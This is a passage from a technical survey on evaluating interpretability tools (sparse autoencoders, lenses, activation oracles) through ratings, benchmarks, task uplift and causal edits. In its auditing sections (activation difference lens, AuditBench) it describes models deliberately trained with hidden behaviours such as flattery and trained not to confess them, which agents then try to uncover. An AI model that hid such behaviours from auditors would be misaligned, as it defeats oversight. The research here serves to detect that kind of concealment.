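The usual human test of an SAE latent is to show a rater text on which it is active and ask whether it seems to represent a single concept. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used this test to compare Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. At a given sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's cross-entropy no more than the other two did. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, in random order. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the distribution of answers was similar for all three designs.

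The study follows the method of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, in which five raters judged 150 latents from one model and seven raters judged 192 from another. These are small samples. The later study has 135 ratings per design, so if about half the answers are "yes", a gap of less than about 12 percentage points between two designs' shares of "yes" answers could easily be due to chance.

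So the SAE designs differed in fidelity loss, but people did not find one design's latents clearer than another's. This falls short of a misranking, because an SAE with a lower loss and equally clear latents may well be the better tool. But a lower loss was no evidence that a given latent would be easier to understand.

### Language models as judges

An SAE may have millions of latents, far too many for people to rate, so researchers use language models instead. In the original method, simulation scoring, a model uses a machine-written description of a latent to predict how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In two other methods, which take less compute, the model gives yes-or-no answers. In detection, it decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees marked tokens and decides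 whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

*Jumping Ahead* applied simulation scoring to 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones, matching their order by fidelity, but scores varied much more among latents of the same design than average scores did between designs. The judge predicted activations on the same passages used to write the descriptions, so a description that fitted only those passages could still score well. Even an SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero, though much lower than the trained ones.

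A language model judge can agree with people at a high rate without matching their judgement closely. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the task of the judge, GPT-5-mini, on 30 latents. The model gave the same answer as people 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between their scores was 0.74. If most passages in such a test don't activate the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would also agree with people most of the time, so the correlation is probably the more useful figure.

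Scores based on descriptions depend on both the latent and its description, so a clear latent with a badly written description gets a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this with a version of word intrusion. The judge sees five short passages, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, people averaged 65%, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The people were the researchers, so the correlation shows that the model agrees with experts who know the test well. Claude mostly scored latents lower than the people did, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns too complicated for people to see.

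A method that needed less compute used a small model to measure how similar the passages were in meaning. Its scores matched people's less closely, with a correlation of only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it gave too little weight to the tokens that activated the latent.

For image networks, similarity alone works much better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the two-image test. Let Δ₊ be how much more similar the correct photograph is to the images that activate the unit than to those that don't, and let Δ₋ be the same quantity for the wrong photograph. The estimated chance of a correct answer is

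p = σ( α ( Δ₊ − Δ₋ ) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to a small set of human answers. The correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, and with that much noise even a perfect substitute would reach only about 0.82.

They then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy or hard as predicted. Across 835 networks, the score was lower on average for those that classified images more accurately. An earlier study with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), had also found no gain in interpretability from larger networks, more data or newer designs.

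Topic-model research gives more reason for caution about automated ratings. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that coherence ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, did not capture subtleties in how people interpreted topics. In *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), a language model's topic ratings and its accuracy at finding intruders correlated with each other at only 0.51 to 0.68 on three collections of text. Human ratings and human intrusion results also disagree, so these correlations may partly reflect a real difference between the tasks.

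### Latents from untrained models

Automated scores can also be high when there is no learned computation to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

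This seems to happen because a random network still passes on information about its input. If every occurrence of "river" enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent that is active on "river", and a judge can describe that latent and predict when it is active almost perfectly. The description is true but doesn't show anything about what the model learned in training.

To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens. This measure can't replace the fuzzing score, though, because the control with a fuzzing score near chance had the most varied tokens.

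Fidelity losses don't solve the problem either, because the fraction of variance explained was also broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered doesn't apply, since a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE. Fuzzing scores separated the smallest trained and random models more clearly, and earlier work on one-layer models and on chess also found clear differences. The overlap doesn't occur in every case, but it is a good reason to report the score for a random copy of the model alongside the trained model's score.

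The random SAE in *Jumping Ahead* is a different baseline, which tests whether training the SAE helps. A random copy of the model tests whether the latents depend on anything the model learned. An SAE could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

### Looking clear and helping people predict

Asking people whether an output looks clear tests its plausibility. Suppose a rater sees many dog photographs that activate a unit and concludes that the unit detects dogs' faces. The rater would call the unit just as clear if it detected only eyes, because dogs' eyes and faces appear together. The people who preferred sharper restored images were also judging how the images looked, not whether the details were true.

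People's own sense of understanding isn't a reliable guide. In Ross and colleagues' simpler test, participants reported nearly the same confidence and understanding for every model, including the ones with the true factors. In the slider task, their reports differed sharply between models and broadly matched their performance. Having to use the numbers to reach a target probably showed people whether they understood those numbers.

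The choice of examples can make a tool look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose found that people were right 78% of the time on passages where latents were most active, compared with 65% over the whole range of activation. A paper that shows only the strongest examples therefore makes its latents look clearer than they usually are. Picking units because they look interpretable could have a similar effect, although Borowski and colleagues found that such units had only a small, non-significant advantage. Random sampling and hiding the tool's identity from raters guard against both kinds of selection, but a rating still doesn't test whether the interpretation is true.

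A prediction test can catch a plausible but false account if it includes cases where the true and false accounts disagree. The original two-image test often lacks such cases, since a simple similarity formula predicts people's results so well. People may be able to pass it by matching images by eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a harder version with 323 crowdworkers. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly. Someone who thought the unit detected faces when it detected only eyes could get this wrong.

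People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images as references, and did just as well with ordinary photographs. With no references, they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they could guess that the main object mattered. The images added only about seven percentage points. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch didn't improve people's accuracy.

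## Task-based evaluation

The test with covered photographs gave people a job and compared their accuracy with and without a tool's output. Researchers can make the same comparison for any tool. The difference is the tool's uplift:

uplift = success with the tool − success without it

The user can be a person, a fixed procedure such as training a classifier on SAE latents, or an agent (a language model that calls tools and works through many steps by itself). A tool that only repeats what the user already knows scores 0, and one that misleads its user scores below 0.

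### Planted answers and open questions

In some tasks, researchers plant or label the answer in advance. They might train a model to be secretly loyal to one country and ask an agent to discover the loyalty, or collect biographies of nurses and professors and look for latents that separate the two professions. The known-answer evaluations of NLAs work this way. These tasks are easy to score, but they test only for things researchers thought of, and planting a behaviour can leave traces that a natural behaviour wouldn't.

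Open-ended tasks involve explaining something a model does without special training, such as an odd mistake. Nobody knows the true cause, so researchers score the explanation indirectly, for example by whether it predicts what the model does when the prompt changes.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* because most work on SAEs measured only whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and focused on those for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Two of their eight measures are loss recovered and automated interpretability scoring. The other six give the latents to a fixed procedure:

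| Measure | What the procedure does |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Finds the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and trains a classifier on that latent |
| Feature absorption | Checks how often the latent for a word's first letter fails on a word it should detect while other latents take its place |
| RAVEL | Edits latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that it still gives French as the language |
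| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to hazardous biology, and checks that the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes latents for an irrelevant attribute that a classifier has wrongly learned to use |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes latents for one class, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse |

For SCR, the researchers train a classifier on male professors and female nurses, so it can use either gender or profession. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

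SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy comes from a classifier trained on profession directly. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best is 95%, the score is 15/35, or about 0.43. TPP is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted classes' classifiers minus the average drop for the others. If the targeted classifiers lose 30 points and the others lose 5, the score is 0.25.

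With fewer than 100 latents active per token, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Yet with 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs generally scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. P-annealing SAEs also beat Gated SAEs on absorption despite recovering less loss.

The fidelity and task-based rankings mostly agreed that ReLU SAEs were the weakest design. They recovered the least loss and did worse than every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but they had the best single-latent probing results when more than 200 latents were active.

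Loss recovered was also a poor guide for choosing dictionary size. Larger dictionaries recovered more loss in every design, and their latents scored better on automated interpretability. But absorption worsened, slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for the others, and most designs also did worse on SCR.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The training objective causes absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for female names and another for the name "Lily". When the text contains "Lily", both should be active. But if the "Lily" latent's direction includes the direction for female names, the general latent can stay off. The reconstruction is the same with one fewer active latent, so this solution scores better on an objective that rewards sparsity. Anyone who uses the general latent to find female names will then miss every occurrence of "Lily".

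Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, saw this happen in a small model trained on children's stories. Their remedy is to train nested dictionaries together, with the loss

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. In their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, m takes five values from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, so a general latent among them can't leave "Lily" to a later one.

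With 40 active latents per token, they compared this design with BatchTopK, which recovered the most loss in *SAEBench* among SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

BatchTopK's FVE is two points higher than the other design's, but its absorption rate is about ten times as high. FVE therefore clearly misranks the two designs for anyone who wants one latent to stand for one concept. The comparison is cleaner than most because both designs were trained on the same data, in the same order, with the same settings.

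Spliced-in cross-entropy was less misleading than FVE here. With more active latents, the Matryoshka SAEs had about the same spliced-in loss as the others despite their worse reconstruction. But the Matryoshka design took about 50% longer to train, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it was often no better than the others above 200 active latents. Its advantage on SCR didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, whose concepts may be too weak for the test. The two papers share two authors, so the benchmark isn't an independent check on the design.

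### Clear latents and steering

SAEs can be ranked by how easy their latents are to describe instead of by reconstruction. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking predicts how well SAEs steer a model towards a latent's concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated how well the steered text expressed the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a latent that got the concept across but ruined the text scored badly.

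The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of SAE pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between automated interpretability and steering, τ was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The two scores therefore put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active latents. At about 520 active latents, τ was −0.22, but with 15 SAEs per level, that figure is compatible with no link.

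Many latents have little effect on the output even when they are easy to interpret, so Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over an earlier selection method, and the association with interpretability disappeared. That result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because their outline of the analysis compares interpretability with each SAE's gain from selection, and SAEs that already steered well may have had less to gain. Steering is also only one use of latents, and one that reliably detects a concept can be informative even if adding its direction doesn't change the output.

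### SAEs against simple methods

A ranking of SAEs doesn't show that any of them is worth using. For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative to an SAE is logistic regression on the whole activation. This classifier has access to everything the SAE had, so the SAE can't add information, but it could still outperform the classifier by presenting the information in a form that is easier to learn from, especially when there are few labelled examples.

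*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for such an advantage. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that, in that study, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. Chanin also cites work in which SAE steering worked less well than prompting the model. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on such tasks and gave its SAE research lower priority.

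SAEs beat some weak alternatives. In *SAEBench*, probes on single latents were clearly more accurate than probes on single coordinates of the activation, which reached 65%. But on RAVEL, the trained SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored about 0.72 to 0.74, while a method trained specifically for the task scored 0.87 on the same layer of the same model.

Given these results, SAEs are a poor choice for someone who already has labels for the concept. The results are much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts nobody has labelled, because logistic regression can't be used for that task.

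### Finding what a model was trained on

Auditing tests come closer to discovery. Researchers train a model to have some trait and ask an agent to find it. The agent doesn't get a list of candidates, so it has to form its own hypotheses.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested a simple tool on 33 such models. Their activation difference lens runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference between their activations:

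δ = E[ h_tuned − h_original ]

They compute δ separately for each of the first five tokens, decode it into vocabulary tokens, and add it to the activations to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the decoded tokens included "Culinary", and the steered model inserted recipes into unrelated answers.

A GPT-5 agent received these results and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30%. Agents without the lens could send 50 prompts but reached only 39% and 1%. They also saw ordinary answers to the prompts used for steering, so the lens's advantage didn't come from having more example text. With the lens results and no prompts, the agent identified the subject for 82% of the models.

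A fidelity loss would give this tool no credit. The vector δ is an input-blind output, the same for every text, so its FVE as a reconstruction of the activation differences at its own token position is exactly 0. δ is still informative because the agent's question is about the model rather than any particular text, and averaging removes what varies between texts while keeping what the training added to all of them.

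The tool's success may not carry over to natural behaviour. Minder and colleagues attribute the signal to overfitting on narrow data. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting. General chat training also left little or no detectable trace. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when creating test models.

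### AuditBench

A tool that works on one kind of planted trait may fail on another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the training to see how much this matters. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

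An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. Here are some of the 13 configurations:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
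| A helper that writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, but made little difference on models trained with example conversations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

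In this test, an unusual filter limited the agent to logit lens readouts at positions where the KL divergence from the model's final output was above a threshold. The researchers therefore kept the readouts that a fidelity loss would penalize, presumably because the others would only repeat the output. The lens still wasn't useful to this agent.

A tool can get a poor result even when its output contains useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found tools that revealed accurate evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent. Some agents hardly used the tool, some couldn't separate the evidence from noise, and some saw the evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it. The SAE and lens readings also came from 50 generic prompts, so a secret loyalty that appears only in certain political conversations might not have been active on any of them.

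### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs helped agents find a planted flaw. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Would this change your answer?* whether NLAs and two other tools also help with natural behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's answers for something unexpected and tests possible causes by editing the prompt.

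In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of a short function as 2 to 9, when the function actually returned values from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names "max" and "min" were apparently the cause, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. A second agent then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It works either from the text alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools: an NLA, an SAE with labelled latents, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

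None of the tools gave any uplift. This held for both models under study, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and for predictors from three companies. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help either. The tools' outputs did change the predictor's answers, but cases where they helped were offset by cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

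The outputs usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For true claims, the NLA texts explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. A predictor that already has the conversation and the proposed edit gains little from reading both concepts again.

This is strong evidence against using these tools to judge a cause that has already been proposed. It is weaker evidence about whether they help in proposing causes, because the predictor receives the hypothesis as part of the claim. A tool that suggested the parameter names as a cause would get no credit for it. The test also excludes tools that change the model's activations, since an agent that could run such experiments might get the answer directly.

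### When the agent can do without the tool

A strong agent may solve a task from the text alone, so its success with a tool doesn't show whether the tool helped. In *AuditBench*, for instance, some models flattered users in ordinary conversation, and the agent could detect this by chatting with them. Subtracting the text-only result corrects for this, but the uplift still depends on which agent uses the tool.

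Suppose that, from the text alone, a strong agent can solve 80 of 100 cases and a weak agent can solve none. Tool A reveals the answer in 60 of the cases the strong agent can already solve. Tool B reveals it in only 10 cases, none of which anyone could solve from the text. The weak agent gains 60 points from A and 10 from B, while the strong agent gains nothing from A and 10 points from B, so the ranking reverses.

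Neither ranking is wrong, because a tool's value depends on who uses it. But a result from an older, weaker agent may not hold for a newer one. The advantage Bazzani and Mossing found for NLA texts also depended on the reader. Testing several agents, including one that sees only the tool's output, as Minder and colleagues' agent did, would show whether a tool lacks information or supplies information the agent already has.

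### An audit of SAEBench

Benchmarks can also rank tools by something other than their quality. Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, ran three checks on six of its measures.

The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Some measures barely changed, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. TPP with 50 latents removed was much noisier. Its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

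Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse. Even with 10 latents removed, a standard setting, SCR scores fell for two of four SAEs.

The last check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, each with room for about 4,000 directions, and measured how closely their latents matched the true ones. These are the rank correlations between that match and each benchmark score:

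| Score | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, directions the SAEs had room for | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, directions they had no room for | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR ranked an SAE built from the true directions below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even in the first column, where it looks acceptable. TPP correlated better with quality on directions the SAEs weren't expected to represent, so it seems to measure something else. *SAEBench* reported higher TPP for SAEs trained on a random copy of a model than for those trained on the real one, although differences in the classifiers' starting accuracy could explain that.

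Chanin recommends dropping both measures, which are two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs led. The evidence for these SAEs now comes mainly from absorption, which Chanin didn't audit because it tests for one particular fault, and from RAVEL, whose combined score had little noise. The absorption gap of 0.49 to 0.05 is large, but the test covers only the first letters of words.

MSE, a fidelity loss, separated SAEs more clearly and steadily during training than any task measure did. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 were reconstruction measures. On nine others, the best variant was different for each of three training seeds. Someone choosing between similar SAEs by a single task score would therefore often be choosing by chance. MSE gives repeatable results, but Chanin points out that a repeatable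 measure can still measure the wrong thing.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether the tasks require an SAE to learn much. Besides the SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points, it included SAEs with one part fixed at random. Some had fixed directions, so training determined only when each latent was active. Others had a fixed encoder, which largely determines when latents are active, and learned the directions and the activation thresholds.

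| What stayed random | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The first column comes from JumpReLU SAEs and the other two from BatchTopK SAEs, so only comparisons within a column are exact. SAEs constrained to stay near random directions scored about the same as the trained ones on editing (0.73 against 0.72) and slightly lower on probing (0.69 against 0.72).

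Probing is easy to pass because the procedure chooses the best latent from about 74,000. With that many candidates, some will track almost any common concept by chance. The SAEs with random directions could still learn when to activate their latents, so their latents weren't fully random. The random-encoder SAEs are closer to a test of random latents, and they scored below the trained SAEs but well above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

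In this comparison, variance explained differed by 0.27 between the fully trained SAEs and those with random directions, while probing results did not differ. If learned directions are more informative than random ones, only the fidelity loss ranked the two kinds of SAE correctly.

### Whether usefulness is the right standard

Researchers disagree about how much weight task results should carry. Some want to judge tools by usefulness, arguing that success at something people care about is the best evidence available because nobody can check a decomposition against a language model's true features. Comparing tools with simple methods also guards against self-deception. SAE designs improved on reconstruction for years before tests showed how often logistic regression or a prompt performed better.

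Others object that the available tasks tend to be ones that simple methods can already solve. A benchmark needs known answers, and someone can usually train a classifier on them. But interpretability matters most when nobody knows what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in *SAEBench* that their labelled concepts cover a small fraction of what a model represents, and that scores may miss what researchers learn by studying latents by hand. A tool could also do badly because agents haven't learned to use it yet.

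Evaluators can answer the objection about discovery by making discovery the task. Auditing tests and CHIVE don't require a classifier for a known concept, and one tool, the activation difference lens, does very well on an auditing test. The defence that users need more practice is also hard to refute, because someone can offer it after any negative result. It is less convincing when several strong agents get no uplift even after a serious attempt to improve how they use the tools, as happened with CHIVE.

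Positive results are more informative than negative ones. Uplift over a well-run text-only baseline shows that the tool gave that user something useful, while a lack of uplift shows only that this user gained nothing from it on this task. A useful tool can still describe the model wrongly, since SAEs held close to random directions were as good as trained ones at editing facts about cities.

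## Causal tests

A causal test checks whether a tool describes the model correctly. The researcher changes the part of the model that the tool identifies and sees whether the output changes as the description implies.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Take the earlier prompt that describes Mars without naming it and asks for its colour, and suppose a tool labels a direction v, of length 1, as "Mars". The researcher runs the model normally and records the output, then runs it again with the same weights and a changed activation h at one layer and position. The later layers compute on the changed activation, and everything before it stays the same. If the label is right, four kinds of edit should have predictable results:

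| Test | New activation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (v·h) v | "Red" becomes less likely |
| Steering | h + αv, on an unrelated prompt | The model starts to mention Mars |
| Patching | The activation from a prompt about Neptune, whole or only along chosen directions | The answer moves from "red" towards "blue" |
| Swapping | h with its amounts of "Mars" and "Neptune" exchanged | The answer becomes "blue" |

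With an SAE, the researcher also has to hold its reconstruction error fixed. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) sets one latent to zero and adds the error back, so the activation loses only that latent's contribution. Without this step, the result would also include the effect of replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction. Mean ablation, a less disruptive version, sets the latent to its average value over the task.

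Any large enough edit will disturb the output, so the result needs a control. The usual control is an edit of equal size in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that this control is too easy to beat when the noise is spread evenly over all directions, and that the difference between two real activations is a fairer comparison.

A large effect shows that a direction matters to the output, but not that its label is right. Another control is therefore to remove the same direction on a prompt about a different concept. Removing "Mars" should have little effect on a prompt about Neptune. If it also makes "blue" less likely there, the direction probably represents planets in general, even though removing it would have a much larger effect than removing a random direction on the prompt about Mars. The *JLence* swaps failed in this way when replacing "France" with "China" also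 changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing.

### Why averaged outputs tend to fail

A researcher can't tell from an averaged output what specifically to change. Suppose a researcher uses a tool's reconstructions to patch from prompt A into prompt B, so that the edit is x̂_A − x̂_B. If the tool can't distinguish the prompts and outputs the same average for both, the edit is zero and the patch has no effect.

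Suppose the model's answer depends on the sign of the earlier target, which is +1 or −1, and one tool reports that sign correctly 70% of the time. When the tool outputs +1, the researcher can predict that setting the value to −1 will change the answer and that setting it to +1 won't. This prediction is right 70% of the time. With a tool that always outputs 0, the researcher can only guess which setting will change the answer. The first tool therefore does better on the causal test, even though the constant tool has the lower MSE (1.0 versus 1.2).

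This test can also misrank tools. The tool that is always wrong about the sign would fail every prediction, even though its output fully reveals the sign.

We can still derive predictions from some averaged outputs. A text that mentions only "a man's name" implies that patching in a woman's name should change a later "he" to "she". The activation difference lens's averaged vector also still steers the fine-tuned model. An average fails only where it has removed the distinction the test depends on.

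### Comparing tools by their edits

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, proposed comparing SAEs, lenses and probes by how well they let people control a model. (A probe is a classifier trained to detect one concept in activations.) In their framework, a tool encodes an activation into readable numbers, the researcher raises one of them, and a decoder turns the result back into an activation. For a lens with matrix D, the steps are

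z = xD, then zᵢ → α · max(z), then x̂′ = z′D⁺

where zᵢ is the number for one token, such as "yoga", and D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D. SAEs come with a decoder, and for a probe the researcher adds a multiple of its direction. The same α can mean a small edit for one tool and a huge one for another, so Bhalla and colleagues compared tools at equal values of ‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖.

One study tested whether edits made with interpretability tools could get four models to mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the word or phrase appeared in the output. The logit and tuned lenses generally did best, with success rates of about 50% and 60% while the text stayed nearly as coherent as usual. SAEs and probes needed much larger edits. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these tools.

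Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results mainly to bad labels. One latent labelled as references to coffee actually responded to beans and coffee beans, so it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. The probes had classified every test sentence correctly but still steered poorly, probably because they had learned features that were only correlated with the topic in their training data.

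The test favours lenses, because a lens direction for "yoga" is built to make the model output that word. Success shows that the direction promotes the word, but the model may not use that direction when it reasons about yoga. This may explain why the tuned lens did well here but badly when Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate concepts. SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits for the same topic, even when both worked, so a successful edit doesn't identify the only direction that carries a concept. No tool did consistently well across models on religious language, gendered language or French.

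On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, even simple methods outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with latents they had matched to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still fell short of prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for whether the text contained the target concept.

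The selected latents steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so better labels don't fully explain the result. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of what well-chosen latents can do than of how a typical latent performs.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms a latent's true label. This claim seems too strong. A latent for American sports in general could increase mentions of baseball and get a high rating under the label "baseball", because the rating doesn't measure what else the latent promotes.

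Researchers may be able to predict where steering will work before they try it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens strongly predicts how well steering works, even though it has a higher KL divergence than the tuned lens.

### Editing an NLA's explanation

An NLA lets researchers write an intervention in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA text already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. The difference between the two vectors, Δ, gave the edit:

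h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

They applied it only at the line break. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. Steering worked in only about half of the trials, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the vector for the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. One reason may be that Δ cancels any error the two reconstructions share, while a full replacement keeps it. The same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

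The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text for the token at the end of the formula, and averaged the resulting vectors over five texts. Adding the average at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so this is better evidence that the NLA text described something the model used to choose its answer.

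However, the effect is fragile. Whether the model gives even numbers in the first place depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public API.

Both experiments also leave open how much the original explanation contributed. The reconstructor might produce a useful "reward to penalty" direction from any text containing those words. Making the same change in an explanation of an unrelated passage would test this. If the resulting vector worked just as well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor is good at turning words into steering vectors, but would provide little evidence about whether the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

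### Activations outside their normal range

An edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce such activations. A test might then fail even though the label is right, because the edit damages the text the model writes. It might also succeed because the later layers respond to the strange activation in a way they never do in ordinary use.

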